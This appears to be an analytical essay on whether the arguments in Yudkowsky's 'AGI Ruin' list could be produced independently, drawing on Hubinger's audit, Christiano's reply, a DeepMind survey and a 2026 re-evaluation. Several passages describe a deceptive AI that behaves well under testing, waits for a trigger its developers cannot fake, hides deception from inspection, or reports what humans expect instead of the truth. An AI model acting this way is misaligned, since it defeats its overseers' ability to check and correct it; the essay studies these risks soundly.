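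Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace proposed an explanation of how species change in 1858. Individuals of a species vary, and more are born than can survive. Those whose variations suit their surroundings tend to live longer and leave more offspring, so over many generations the species changes. Thomas Huxley recalled that when he first mastered the idea in Darwin's book, he thought he had been extremely stupid not to have thought of it himself. He wrote that the facts about variation, adaptation and the struggle for existence were well known, but that none of his circle had suspected they could explain how species change.

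Huxley had the facts, the training and years of argument about the question. He didn't originate the theory, but he could assess it once he saw it. He took it up as a working hypothesis, and in his earliest reviews he said that its foundation was insecure until breeders had produced varieties that were more or less infertile with each other. He was still saying so in 1887. It would be odd to call this deference to Darwin, who disagreed with him about it.

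Huxley's example is less clear-cut than his famous remark suggests. Cain, in *How Extremely Stupid*, could find no use of the remark in print before 1887, so it is a recollection from almost thirty years later. Richards (2009), in *Darwin's theory of natural selection and its moral purpose*, calls it "famous but puzzling". Clark University's *Darwin's Bulldog* explains that Huxley championed evolution but never fully accepted natural selection as its explanation, and for years preferred to think that new forms appear in jumps. Darwin attended one of Huxley's lectures in 1860 and complained afterwards that he "gave no just idea of natural selection".

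Huxley may have understood the theory less well than he remembered, or he may have dwelt on the parts he believed. Either way, Darwin thought his best-known defender had explained the theory badly, even though Huxley had formed his own view of the evidence. A pessimist who hears allies explain AI risk badly may be in Darwin's position. The bad explanations would be a reason to doubt how well the allies understand the argument, but only weak evidence that they believe it on trust.

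Wallace is the better example of originating an idea. In his *Acceptance Speech on Receiving the Darwin-Wallace Medal* (1909), he said that the idea came to Darwin in October 1838 and to himself, independently, in February 1858. He thought it out in a few hours, wrote it down and posted it to Darwin, all within a week. Darwin had spent the intervening twenty years collecting evidence, although his friend the geologist Charles Lyell had urged him to publish before somebody else did. In 1857 Darwin knew of nobody else who had the theory, but if he had concluded that nobody else could produce it, Wallace would have proved him wrong within months.

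Wallace also asked why he and Darwin had succeeded when so many of the greatest intellects of the time had failed. He credited mainly their interests and experience rather than their intelligence. Both had been keen beetle collectors when young, and so had seen how many species differ only in small outward details. Both had travelled in places where they could not help noticing how species were distributed, and had a lot of time alone to think about it. Both also owed something to Thomas Malthus's account of the checks that keep populations down. Darwin read it two years after his voyage, while Wallace had read it before he went abroad and suddenly remembered it in 1858. Wallace compared its effect to friction on a specially prepared match. He thought Huxley, Spencer and Lyell had great ability but had taken up other lines of research early in life and lacked the collector's turn of mind.

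Wallace was a modest man explaining his own luck fifty years after the event, and presumably many other beetle collectors read Malthus without discovering natural selection. But by his account, even he and Darwin did not start from nothing, since Malthus prompted them both. If originating an idea depends this much on what a person happens to have seen and read, then failing to originate it is weak evidence about whether they can judge it.

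Wallace's speech includes another case in which the first people to state an idea didn't understand it best. Wells, Matthew and Prichard had stated the principle of natural selection before Darwin, but Wallace says they didn't know enough about species, or weren't interested enough in the problem, to see how the principle applied to it. They understood the principle's importance less well than Huxley did when he read about it in a book.

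Checking an idea is usually much easier than having it. Christiano writes that this is true of research and development in virtually every domain, and he thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to doubt it. He is discussing whether people could check research done by AI systems, but a pessimist who shares Yudkowsky's doubts might say that arguments about alignment are also unusually hard to check. That would be a better reason to suspect that people believe these arguments on trust than the fact that few people came up with them.

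### Passing for an opponent

Another way to measure how well people understand a view is to see whether they can pass for someone who holds it. The economist Bryan Caplan suggested this in a post for Econlib (2011) and called it an ideological Turing test. In an ordinary Turing test, a judge converses with a human and a computer, and the computer passes if the judge can't reliably tell them apart. Caplan, a libertarian, was answering the liberal economist Paul Krugman, who had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't explain what liberals think.

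Caplan thought the reverse was true among academics and offered to bet on it. He would enter a chat room with five liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour and then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians.

Someone can pass an Ideological Turing Test without believing the view or having originated any of it. A good memory might get them through the first few questions, but in an hour a determined audience would probably raise cases they had never seen anyone answer, and they would have to reconstruct the view and apply it. *Ideological Turing Tests*, a page on the Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish, treats a pass as a sign of understanding an opposing ideology "on a deep level".

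A failed test is harder to interpret. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (2011) describes a libertarian's attempt to write as a liberal. More of his readers thought he had failed than succeeded. He partly blamed the set-up, because the readers knew he was a libertarian and were suspicious. He had also left out much of the aggressive rhetoric. A person can get the tone of a view wrong and still understand why people hold it.

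In his reply to the List, Christiano writes that he doesn't think Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test for people who disagree with him. If that is right, Yudkowsky has originated many of the arguments on one side without being able to reconstruct the other side's. This would be a little surprising, because the pessimists are a minority in the safety field. As one of Caplan's readers pointed out, people with minority views tend to do well on these tests because they live among the majority and can't help learning what it thinks.

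It would also make the complaints less reliable. Yudkowsky has a low opinion of the field because of what he thinks other people have failed to notice. Someone who can't state his opponents' reasons is liable to think they have missed a point when they actually disagree with it. Yudkowsky may have done this when he dismissed the reply about gradient descent as rationalisation. Christiano adds that the List doesn't engage with the most serious hopes for solving alignment. He also thinks Yudkowsky is very pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, but mostly ignorant of its current state.

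But Christiano is a party to the dispute, and this is his opinion, not the result of a chat-room test decided by a vote. It isn't obvious that he would pass such a test in the other direction. He says he may be misunderstanding Yudkowsky in places and can't tell whether a more realistic picture of AI development underlies the stories of doom.

Caplan also thought the test could help show who is right. He argues that a position is less likely to be true if people can explain it correctly and still reject it, and more likely to be true if learning to explain it leads almost automatically to agreement. By this standard, well-informed researchers who can explain the case for near-certain doom and remain unpersuaded are evidence against it. Caplan warns that the criterion is imperfect, especially for highly idiosyncratic views, which Yudkowsky's may well be. The pessimists could also deny that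 these researchers have understood them. A proper test, with pessimists asking the questions, would be a reasonable way to find out.

Part of the difficulty may be what the pessimists have published. Christiano thinks that their arguments mostly haven't appeared in a form that other people can examine carefully, and that people who find Yudkowsky's position important should try to understand it well enough to write the arguments down. He also thinks much of the List rests on intuitions, and on ways of thinking that Yudkowsky feels experience has confirmed. When two mathematicians have conflicting intuitions about a theorem, he says, they settle the matter by proof. A reader can't reconstruct an intuition from premises the way they can an argument, so where the List depends on one, even a very able reader who doesn't share it can only discount it or take Yudkowsky's word.

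## Whether others had already made the arguments

Point 41 of *AGI Ruin* starts from the checkable claim that nobody else had written these arguments down before June 2022. Readers began checking it in the comments, and one listed many earlier papers and posts.

The idea that machines might supersede us or take control is older than Yudkowsky. Another commenter pointed out that George Eliot wondered in 1879 whether "steely organisms" would supersede us, and that Alan Turing thought in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control eventually. The commenter thought both were speculating about the long course of evolution, and that planning to do something about it was a much bolder step. Yudkowsky's claim is about the detailed reasons a safe AI would be hard to build, so earlier work counts against him only if it contains those reasons.

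### Hubinger's audit

Evan Hubinger made the most thorough check. He called it "ridiculously unfair" to complain that somebody else should have written the List already, because there are so many thoughts about alignment that any particular selection of them will be new. Even if only 40 points were worth making, a writer could choose 36 of them in more than 91,000 ways, and everyone who writes an overview chooses according to what they personally think matters. Several of Yudkowsky's points also answer particular bad plans, and Hubinger thought there were far too many of these for anyone to have answered each one in advance.

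This answers only the most literal version of the complaint. Yudkowsky would presumably have been happy with someone else's list that had 25 of his points and 15 others. Hubinger's second claim is more serious. He was confident that he, Paul Christiano, Richard Ngo or Scott Garrabrant had already written about every core technical idea in the List, though in different words. Ngo and Garrabrant are also alignment researchers, and Garrabrant and Hubinger both worked at MIRI at the time.

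Hubinger named an earlier piece of writing for almost all of points 1 to 36. He described the few exceptions as replies to bad plans, and he left out the last seven points, which are about the safety field. He cited *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a paper he had co-written, for all or part of ten points. It describes how training might produce a system that pursues a goal of its own, and how such a system might behave well during training to avoid being modified. Point 16, on inner misalignment, contains much of the same argument.

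Some of the matches are loose. For point 3, on the first critical try, Hubinger cited an argument that the first advanced AI matters greatly because later ones will probably resemble it, so either all will be aligned or none will. Yudkowsky considers the first try critical because a failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it. Both arguments imply that the first system is critical, but someone could accept either one and reject the other.

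Hubinger then tested his own work by drawing three random numbers between 1 and 36, and got 32, 34 and 15. Point 34 was one of the replies to bad plans, so he drew again and got 14. For points 32, 15 and 14, he quoted the earlier text so that readers could compare it with Yudkowsky's.

In point 14 Yudkowsky says some problems may appear only once a system is already dangerous, for instance when it has a real option of killing and replacing its programmers. *Risks from Learned Optimization* had said that a deceptive system might look for differences between training and the outside world, including whether it had a good opportunity to act against its programmers. Another reader who compared the two passages accepted the match and thought the paper's case was a sharp example of Yudkowsky's more general idea.

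Point 15 is that fast gains in ability are likely and may break many of the conditions alignment depends on at the same time. Hubinger quoted Ngo's earlier argument that progress might be fast, which would leave people less able to react. Ngo's evidence included game-playing systems that, after years of development, went rapidly from strong amateur to superhuman play. The reader noticed that Ngo's passage doesn't connect this speed to alignment breaking down, but gave the omission little weight.

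The match for point 32 fared worst. Yudkowsky argues there that words show only the surface of human thought, and that a system imitating them can't become powerful unless it contains an intelligence that works out what people would say. He thinks such a system would no longer really be imitating human thought. Hubinger quoted earlier passages of his own, in which he had guessed that systems trained to imitate language could compete with those trained in other ways at general decision-making but not at fine motor control. The reader thought this match was "quite off the mark" because Yudkowsky's point is that strong imitation requires dangerous thinking, which Hubinger's passages don't discuss.

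One match is good, one covers about half the point and one fails. That doesn't support a claim about *every* core technical idea, but three matches are too few to tell how far short the claim falls. If only one in ten of Hubinger's matches were bad, a random three would still include at least one bad match about 27% of the time. If half were bad, a random three would include no more than one bad match half the time. A bad match also doesn't prove that the idea was new, since someone may have published it where Hubinger didn't look.

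The reader who rejected the match for 32 still sympathized with Yudkowsky's complaint for another reason. The earlier writings contain many parts of the argument, but this reader thought the List explained much more clearly and frankly why events seem likely to end in catastrophe. That seems a fair description of what was new in it, since a researcher can publish a careful paper on one way training might go wrong without ever saying that everybody will probably die.

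### Adding to the List

Another commenter agreed with Hubinger that the List contained little unpublished material, but thought he had answered the wrong complaint. In this commenter's view, Yudkowsky is bothered that nobody else seems to be discovering new things to put on such a list. Even *Risks from Learned Optimization* might not count as a new discovery. The commenter remembered that something had prompted its authors to write it, and imagined Yudkowsky seeing it as a publishable version of "demons", an older name for the unwanted goal-seekers the paper describes, and learning nothing new from it.

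A bibliography can't answer this version of the complaint, because an answer would need ideas that Yudkowsky didn't already have. Yudkowsky challenged Hubinger to supply such ideas by inviting him to add to the List, and remarked that much of the field was Yudkowsky himself in trenchcoats.

Hubinger replied with an impromptu list of five difficulties. The first concerns adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a system misbehave and then train it not to. Some things are much easier to check than to produce. For example, a system can check the factors of an enormous number by multiplying them, but nobody can find those factors in a reasonable time. A deceptive system could therefore wait, before misbehaving, for a signal that it would recognise at once but its developers could never produce in a test. Hubinger concluded that adversarial training can't guarantee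 that a system isn't deceptive.

Hubinger also argued that no tool for looking inside a finished system could prove it safe unless people also had access to how it was trained, because the system might have hidden its deception with something like encryption. Another difficulty comes from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general method can tell, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has some property, unless all programs have the property or none do. He pointed out that people could get round this by checking for some feature of the mechanism that guarantees the behaviour. His remaining two difficulties were that a preference for one kind of program may not carry over when the system itself searches for programs, and that a system that cares only about its next step may still deceive people if it cooperates with copies of itself.

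Yudkowsky encouraged Hubinger to turn these difficulties into a post and to keep going for as long as he could. He also said that he had been trying to list more central difficulties, though he thought many people could benefit from reading a hundred non-central ones. This changes the complaint again, from nobody adding difficulties to nobody adding central ones. A commenter replied that people probably disagree about which ones are central, as Hubinger had already said.

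The trenchcoat remark, if true, weakens Hubinger's audit in one respect. If the four researchers in the audit all learned the ideas from Yudkowsky, directly or through others, the earlier papers would be evidence that he had influential colleagues, not that other people could have reached the same ideas without him.

But the remark is about where the ideas came from, which doesn't settle who understands them. Most school geometry goes back to Euclid, yet mathematicians don't take it on his word. Hubinger and his co-authors had to set out the conditions in which training would produce a system with its own goal, and then ask whether that system would come to share its makers' goal or only pretend to. They couldn't have done that by trusting Yudkowsky, even if the original idea was his. People who can extend an idea this far could presumably rebuild it if they lost it, and so would pass the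 regeneration test.

### Comparable work elsewhere

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano's reply to the List (19 June 2022), ends its many disagreements with one about point 41. Christiano thinks the List reveals little about what other people could write. He considers it mostly rhetoric or teaching, which others in the field shouldn't have made a priority, and he thinks Yudkowsky's choice of which ideas are important mainly reflects his own unusual interests. He also thinks that because the List consists mostly of points people had made before and rants about them, it is mainly evidence about Yudkowsky as a writer.

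Christiano's most important reason is that more careful arguments about more important difficulties already existed. His example is a report on "eliciting latent knowledge" from the Alignment Research Center, an organisation he founded. The report is about how to get an AI to tell people what it knows, even when they can't check. He counts at least ten difficulties in it of the same type and severity as the roughly twenty technical ones he finds in the List. About half of the ten are also in the List. He thinks the other half are, if anything, more important, because they affect the strategies people are realistically likely to use.

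One chain among his ten difficulties shows what he means. Suppose an AI guards a vault, and people train it to answer questions about what is inside by rewarding the answers they judge to be right. People make mistakes, so the AI will learn to repeat them. Point 20 of the List also warns about systematic human errors. Even if the trainers made no mistakes, the AI could earn every reward by predicting what a person would say, because an AI that understands the world well already has some model of how people think. During training this works as well as telling the truth. But if a thief later puts a picture of the treasure in front of the camera, a person looking at the footage would say the treasure was safe, and so would the AI, even if it knew about the thief. Christiano adds that the problem remains if the AI has no ready-made model of people. If its own concepts are complicated and alien,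 learning to predict human answers from scratch may still be simpler than learning to translate what it knows into human terms.

Christiano was judging his own organisation's work, and he gave no argument for why the difficulties are equally severe. Yudkowsky could also reply that, if only about five of the ten overlap, some fifteen of the List's twenty are not among Christiano's examples. The report still looks very much like the work of people who notice lethal difficulties on their own, though it isn't an earlier version of the List. Hubinger had also cited the report as the earlier source for two of Yudkowsky's points.

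The last of Christiano's ten arguments is nearly the same as one of Hubinger's five. Developers might favour AI systems that answer quickly, hoping that this makes honesty the easiest policy. But a system's quickest approach may be to search for another program inside itself and use the first one that works. A slow program may be quicker to find than a fast one, and then the hoped-for benefit disappears. Hubinger had offered this argument as something the List left out. Christiano didn't say whether he counted it among the half that overlap, and one of the two may have got it from the other.

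Other people said they had written, or started, something similar. One commenter on the List had made their own, somewhat similar by their description, list of sources of AI risk. Until recently they had been consistently more pessimistic than Yudkowsky, and in 2004 they had argued on a mailing list against his institute's attempt to build a safe AI. They now put the chance of a good outcome at about 20%. They had spent years in the same circles as Yudkowsky, so they didn't develop their ideas in isolation, but they can't have borrowed their pessimism from him if they were already more pessimistic than he was in 2004.

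Another commenter had planned an interactive version in which every approach to alignment ends with everyone dead, and smugly (their word) reported that their notes covered much of the same ground. Yet another felt they hadn't learned much from the List. Such claims are easy to make afterwards, because a clear argument can easily feel like something one already knew. Still, they fit the explanation from the commenter who thought Yudkowsky had missed a third option, that people who could have written the List had better things to write.

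### Eight researchers at DeepMind

In August 2022, members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published their reactions to all 43 points. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* gives eight people's ratings, on a scale from agree to disagree, and their unsigned comments. They spoke for themselves, not for the company or for all of its safety researchers.

The team agreed most with nine points, including the claims that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over (point 2), that training for one goal may produce a system that pursues another (16) and that resisting correction comes naturally to a system that reasons from goals to actions (23). It disagreed most with four, two of which are complaints about the safety field. Another is point 6, the claim that somebody has to use an AI for a "pivotal act", one large task that stops everyone else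 from building an AI that destroys the world. The respondents agreed that the dangerous period has to end but thought that cooperation, regulation or better alignment research could end it. The team was most divided on sixteen other points, including the claim that capabilities generalise further than alignment (21).

These eight people accepted much of the pessimists' case, but their comments suggest they weren't simply accepting all of it. The ratings make them look closer to Yudkowsky than they were. The post acknowledges that people often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much danger it implied, and that it should have asked for two separate scores. One respondent called point 14 "misleadingly true" because researchers can create similar problems to study before the first critical try. Another mostly agreed with point 23 but thought people could avoid building systems that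 pursue goals so relentlessly.

The survey has other limits. Some respondents rated the original text and others rated summaries of a sentence or two, although all of them had read the List at some time. The tables sort each row from agreement to disagreement, so readers can't follow one person's answers from point to point. Some respondents also referred to Christiano's reply by number instead of giving their own reasons. If they were deferring to anyone in these cases, it was to Christiano, Yudkowsky's best-known critic. They may well have thought his objections through, but the survey can't count as eight opinions formed independently of him.

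Most of the team rejected point 39, where Yudkowsky writes that he has little hope of getting alignment work from people who needed someone else to persuade them. One respondent found it wild to think that only people who came up with all the arguments themselves could make progress, and thought every research field was a counterexample. This seems right about research in general. Yudkowsky could answer that alignment is unusual because researchers get so little feedback from their failures, but he would need to show that this difference is large enough to matter.

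The team was divided on point 41. One person mostly agreed, but suggested that reading the List could be one of several things that together produce a real alignment researcher. Another wrote that they "both could have and often literally have written" the arguments in the List that they agreed with. This respondent hadn't thought such a document particularly useful, given what already existed, except to the extent that it "shocks people into action".

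That is the most direct denial of Yudkowsky's claim in the survey, but it covers only the arguments the respondent accepts. Nobody outside the team can tell how many those are or look up what the person wrote. The survey's summary of point 41 also leaves out the requirement to write the List without prompting. A researcher who had learned the arguments from Yudkowsky years earlier and explained them many times since could honestly say the same thing. This hardly matters for the charge of deference, since someone who often writes out an argument in their own words probably isn't taking it on trust.

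Point 32, the one Hubinger failed to match, is among those on which the team split. Christiano had also found it fairly plausible but far from obvious, and thought that progress in language models had brought the question closer to fifty-fifty. So of the three points Hubinger checked, the one with the best claim to be new is also one that well-informed people doubt. Some of the List's less original points, such as inner misalignment, are the easiest for the field to accept.

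The survey's organiser hadn't rerun it by the time of a later review, but expected the overall pattern still to hold, perhaps with some movement towards disagreement. The organiser had hoped other groups would run their own versions. A few people asked for the template, but apparently none used it.

### Who has corrected the List

By the standard of point 41, anyone who has corrected the List in an important way is Yudkowsky's peer, whoever had the ideas first.

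Plenty of people have tried. In *Thoughts on List of Lethalities*, Lawsen (2022) tried to record his reactions as he read, before adjusting for what he took the field to think. He isn't an alignment researcher and mainly wanted to encourage others to try the same exercise, a sensible precaution against deference in any direction. Noosphere89 (2024) turned a comment into a long post, *My disagreements with "AGI Ruin"*. But a disagreement is a correction only if it is right, and in 2022 there was little evidence that could show who was right.

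Some of the main objections appeared very early. One commenter under the List proposed deploying AI in small steps, with slightly more independence and higher stakes each time, and using each system to help supervise the next. Each new system would then have to behave well only in conditions slightly different from the last. Yudkowsky asked what exactly the AI would be deployed to do before another company destroyed the world six months later. The commenter answered that it would do alignment research and set up regulators and monitoring. Christiano objected that Yudkowsky conflates two claims, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can't learn anything about it from earlier failures. Christiano accepts the first claim but rejects the second.

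On 19 April 2026 a LessWrong user called lc went back to the List to see how it had held up. In *Reevaluating "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in 2026*, lc agrees with most of it but comes away with a distinctly negative impression of Yudkowsky's perspective, having expected to disagree with his reviewers just as much. Progress in AI, lc thinks, had been kinder to Christiano's predictions than to Yudkowsky's. Several of lc's objections met resistance in the comments:

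| Point of the List | lc's objection | A reply |
|---|---|---|
| 4: the world can't just decide not to build AGI | Governments could stop it for more than two years if they were serious | Yudkowsky said that restraint by powerful actors delays the danger without removing it |
| 8: skill at wanted tasks readily brings skill at unwanted ones | When companies train one skill, it improves much faster than the others | Models still improve across the board, and are weak at the conceptual research that alignment needs |
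| 12: high intelligence is a drastic change from lower intelligence | Developers only have to manage the change from each model to the next | This works for current models but may not for ones able to act against their developers |
| 15: fast gains may break many safeguards at once | No such jump had happened yet | Danger could rise suddenly even if ability rises steadily |
| 30: people can't check any output powerful enough to save the world | AI is far better than lc at finding security flaws, yet lc could follow what it does | The point concerns a system that is trying to fool the person checking |

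Point 8 caused the longest argument. Yudkowsky illustrates it by saying that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. lc replied that AI companies were spending billions of dollars on separate training for separate skills, which would make little sense if skill at one thing readily became skill at everything. An opponent answered that a model trained to be a good software engineer also becomes a good lawyer, and that developers can push one skill only slightly ahead of the rest. Somebody else mostly sided with lc, because they had thought the newer training methods might generalise widely and then saw that they didn't. Figures from inside a company would probably settle most of the dispute, but nobody in the exchange had any. Point 8 was also among the points the DeepMind team agreed with most in 2022, so if lc is right, eight specialists missed the mistake as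 well.

In one case, a critic's prediction does seem to have held up. Yudkowsky argued in point 11 that developers can't train a system on millions of cheap, safe attempts and then use what it learned to save the world. Christiano answered in 2022 that early powerful systems would probably learn from smaller tasks with quick feedback, then combine those abilities in large projects that would at first involve many people. lc thinks this is a very good description of how companies train and use AI in 2026. Working this way also keeps people involved for longer and keeps the systems' work closer to what they practised, which gives developers more chances to catch problems. That doesn't refute Yudkowsky's claim about systems strong enough to kill everyone, but it does affect how much help people can get from AI before such systems exist.

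lc doesn't always side with the critics. Christiano had disputed point 13, which says that many of the problems of superintelligence won't appear in weaker systems. lc thinks Christiano hadn't read it properly, because Yudkowsky had already acknowledged the objection in the same passage. And when a commenter challenged lc's treatment of point 19, about whether anyone knows how to make an AI care about the world itself rather than about what its sensors report, lc conceded having attacked a straw man.

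lc isn't an alignment researcher either, and before writing the re-evaluation could look at four years of new AI systems to see which points had aged badly. Yudkowsky was asking for people who would notice a flaw in June 2022, without seeing those systems. Christiano did that, at least for point 11, so he has a better claim than lc to be a peer by Yudkowsky's test.

Yudkowsky can still deny that these are mistakes, because many of the List's claims are about AI that is "sufficiently powerful", and a defender can always say that no current system qualifies. lc complains at length that the List's arguments depend mostly on such underspecified adjectives, and that Yudkowsky was regularly the only party to these debates not making testable predictions. The complaint is reasonable, but it doesn't make his claims false. On point 23, for example, lc observes that current AI agents accept new instructions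 mid-task without resisting. Some commenters expect this to change as systems become more coherent, and the List contains no prediction of when it would.

lc's post had originally described Yudkowsky as surrounded by people who had predicted the course of AI quite precisely. One commenter objected that this was basically just Christiano, and that even he had made missteps. Another wouldn't accept that. This commenter would not have come up with all of Christiano's arguments, but had agreed with them on seeing them, and said that others had done the same. The first commenter withdrew "basically just" but still doubted that anyone had predicted events precisely, and lc changed the sentence to say that some of the people who argue with Yudkowsky had.

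The commenter who agreed with Christiano had also spent a lot of time on the writings of Yudkowsky and MIRI. Those writings seemed to suggest that an AI would improve itself within days or months, before anything remotely comparable existed. Around 2018 or 2019, the commenter thought this was completely implausible. The commenter wrote that deferring to Yudkowsky and MIRI would have led to bad predictions.

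## Why the arguments may be hard to produce

Even if Hubinger is roughly right that most of the List's ideas had appeared before, only a few people had written about them, and some of those people had worked with Yudkowsky. The complaints may just mean that such arguments are hard to come up with. If so, the complaints are poor evidence that the belief is borrowed. Yudkowsky tried in 2017 to explain what makes this kind of thinking hard, long before he complained that nobody else had written the List.

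### Security mindset

He gives his explanation in two fictional dialogues about computer security. In MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a philanthropist, Amber, asks a security professional, Coral, why it should be harder to make software secure than to make it work. Coral answers that a program that accepts one kilobyte of input can receive about 10²⁴⁰⁰ different inputs. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave, that is only one in 10²³⁰⁰, so testing a billion random inputs a second would almost certainly not find a bad one before the end of the universe. But an attacker who understands the program can choose inputs deliberately and may find a bad one quickly.

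Coral worries more about an attacker's search for failures than about the attacker's malice. Any process that selects strongly for odd behaviour can find failures that chance would never produce. Yudkowsky likewise thinks a capable AI is dangerous because it searches for ways to achieve its goals and may find some its makers never imagined.

Many programmers can imagine an attack and block it, which Coral calls ordinary paranoia. Security mindset, a term Coral takes from the security expert Bruce Schneier, also involves doubting one's own reasons for thinking a system is safe. Coral's example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid worries that somebody will read the file, so they hide it or encrypt it. But a computer that can decrypt the file must keep the key somewhere, and an attacker may find that too. Amber suggests hiding the key elsewhere. Coral asks why not use seven keys in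 seven places, and Amber sees that this is silly but can't say why. It's silly because the hiding places don't fail independently, and someone who has found a way to read the disk directly can probably read all seven.

Coral's solution is to have the computer store a hash of each password instead of the password itself. A hash is a scrambled version that is easy to compute from the password but impractical to turn back into it. When a user types a password, the computer hashes it and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who steals the file still has nothing the computer will accept. The system no longer depends on keeping the file secret, although Coral would still protect the file in case the hash turned out to be weak.

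In an aside from the dialogue, Yudkowsky applies this to AI. He was once discussing how to measure an AI's rate of improvement, in case it had a breakthrough while running overnight. The other person thought an AI was unlikely to improve that fast. Yudkowsky replied that nobody should have to guess how fast it might improve. He said the system should suspend itself after a certain amount of improvement and wait for a programmer, so that it would be safe however fast it improved.

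This may explain why he and his critics misunderstand each other in some of their arguments. He asks whether a design would be safe if AI improved overnight, and they think he is predicting that it will. But this can't excuse all of his confidence, because the List does forecast fast gains. A designer can reasonably guard against an event with a 5% chance of happening, but someone who says that everybody will probably die has to show that the bad events are likely.

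### Worrying without a prompt

In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber has invested in a company that is building drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries, and has asked its head, Mr. Topaz, whether somebody could trick the drones into handing over money. He replied that of course they wouldn't program the drones to give money to just anyone. Coral has never met Mr. Topaz but concludes from this answer that the project is hopeless. Coral says that people who don't show even ordinary paranoia "spontaneously on their own cognizance without external prompting" cannot do security at all.

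Point 41 of the List sets nearly the same test for alignment researchers, in nearly the same words. So Yudkowsky held this view of the skill well before he had a grievance about the List. Coral also thinks the skill is separate from general intelligence and programming ability, and that people who lack it have trouble recognising it in others. If so, a brilliant researcher who lacks the skill might never come up with the arguments.

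Coral warns Amber that a person can "nod along" while a mathematician explains why one line of proof looks promising, and still not become a mathematician. In the List, Yudkowsky uses the same phrase to describe readers who agree with him. In the dialogue, the phrase describes people who follow an explanation without learning to produce one, and it doesn't imply that they believe the mathematician on trust.

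The dialogues are limited evidence for this, since they are fiction and Yudkowsky wrote both parts. Coral's main evidence that the skill is rare and hard to teach is that the Internet is so insecure, but companies' unwillingness to pay for security could also explain that. PayPal is a real case that fits Coral's view poorly. Its founders hadn't expected fraud to be a serious problem, yet the company succeeded largely by getting good at fighting it.

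Some teachers treat security mindset as a habit that people can practise. Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset* asks students to look at the world as Schneier does and write two posts about what they notice. Coral would agree that practice helps, but the assignment prompts students to look for weaknesses, so even excellent posts wouldn't show what they would notice unprompted.

The List is also mostly about holes, and a person could be unusually good at finding them but no better than anyone else at judging whether researchers can design a system without them. *Security Mindset*, a reference page on LessWrong, says that finding holes takes a different mindset from building a tight argument that a system is secure. That kind of argument has to rest on a few assumptions, each nearly certain. People also tend to hear about the systems that attackers broke, not the ones that withstood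 attack, which probably makes a habit of expecting failure look more reliable than it is.

### A field that can succeed without noticing

Ordinary bugs are hard to ignore because they crash the program. Coral says it is extremely common for programmers to fix everything that goes wrong in normal testing and then release a product with holes that only a determined search would find. They learn about these holes when somebody else finds them. Coral doesn't think this is always a mistake, because fixing bugs as they appear may be the best use of limited money if the software can't destroy anything important.

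Christiano accepts a good deal of this about AI, despite his many other disagreements with Yudkowsky. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he writes that companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, so reality won't "force us" to solve it until it's too late. He also points out that researchers in other fields usually choose problems that are barely out of reach. People work on alignment because it matters instead, and there may be no convenient first step. That would help explain the drift towards publishable problems that Yudkowsky complains about in point 38.

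This is probably the best argument that the difficulty is real. Even able and honest people can overlook a problem if nothing in their daily work makes them look at it, so the argument doesn't require Yudkowsky to have a rare gift.

But Christiano thinks researchers can still get feedback on their work by building small models of alignment failures, testing whether their tools for understanding neural networks meet a standard, and trying to answer open theoretical questions. He thinks the lack of outside pressure to solve alignment makes the problem much harder for institutions, but adds less to the scientific difficulty.

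Poor feedback also affects the pessimists, because it can let researchers believe for years in a problem that doesn't exist, just as it can let them miss a real one. Yudkowsky's worries about very capable systems have had as little direct testing as other people's hopes. So poor feedback helps explain why few people came up with the arguments, but it also makes the arguments less certain.

### One argument, step by step

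Points 10 to 13 of *AGI Ruin* form one of its central arguments, and we can guess where someone working it out alone would give up. Suppose a developer wants to be sure that an AI will never try to seize control. The usual method is to let the system act, mark the bad results and adjust it until they stop. This works for wrong sums and rude answers, so a sensible person might well see no reason to think further.

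The developer next has to notice that if an AI seizes control, nobody will be left to mark that result as wrong and correct the AI. Every example in its training must therefore come from a time when it was too weak or too confined to seize control.

The next step is to notice that safety now depends on good behaviour carrying over to a situation that training never included. A careful engineer who got this far would probably decide to test the system in as many different situations as possible, and would think this solved the problem.

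But tests on a weaker system may miss some problems, however many the developer runs, because the system doesn't have those problems yet. A more capable system has options that the weaker one didn't have, and may think in ways the weaker one couldn't.

Worse, a capable system might work out that it is being tested. If its goals differ from its developers', it has a reason to behave well until the tests are over, so a good result is weak evidence that the system is safe. Most people would probably stop here, because everything the developer can see looks like success.

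Last, the developer has to ask what other problems might appear late. Yudkowsky roughly guesses that this kind of deception is about average among a superintelligence's alignment problems in how early it appears. If so, about half of the problems will appear after the system has started to deceive people. He admits that developers could deliberately produce some late problems early to study them. But they would have to predict which ones were coming, manage to produce them, and find solutions that still worked on the real problems.

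That makes five things to notice, none of which requires any mathematics. An argument can be hard to find even if none of its steps is difficult. Suppose that one in four of the people who reach each stage notice the next thing unprompted. Then only one in 1,024 finds the whole argument. If somebody instead explains all five things to a reader who has a 90% chance of accepting each, the reader has a 59% chance of accepting the whole argument. These numbers are invented, and real people who notice one such thing are more likely to notice the next, so the true gap may be smaller.

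Somebody can follow all five steps and still disagree about the conclusion. Christiano thinks researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, everybody dies whatever the later problems are, and if they solve it, they can go on to study those problems. He therefore doesn't think the later problems change the overall odds much. His argument holds only if people can survive the later problems long enough to study them, which Yudkowsky would dispute.

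### The corrigibility challenge

The closest thing to an experiment on this is the challenge in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, where Yudkowsky invited readers to improve on his list of principles for corrigible AI. ("Tag" here means a turn in a collaborative story.) In the novel he was writing the list for, a secret project in a world called dath ilan has worked out in advance how to build a limited AI that is supposed to do one job without destroying the world, in case it ever needs one in a hurry. His list was 2,169 words long, and readers had about a day to write a better one.

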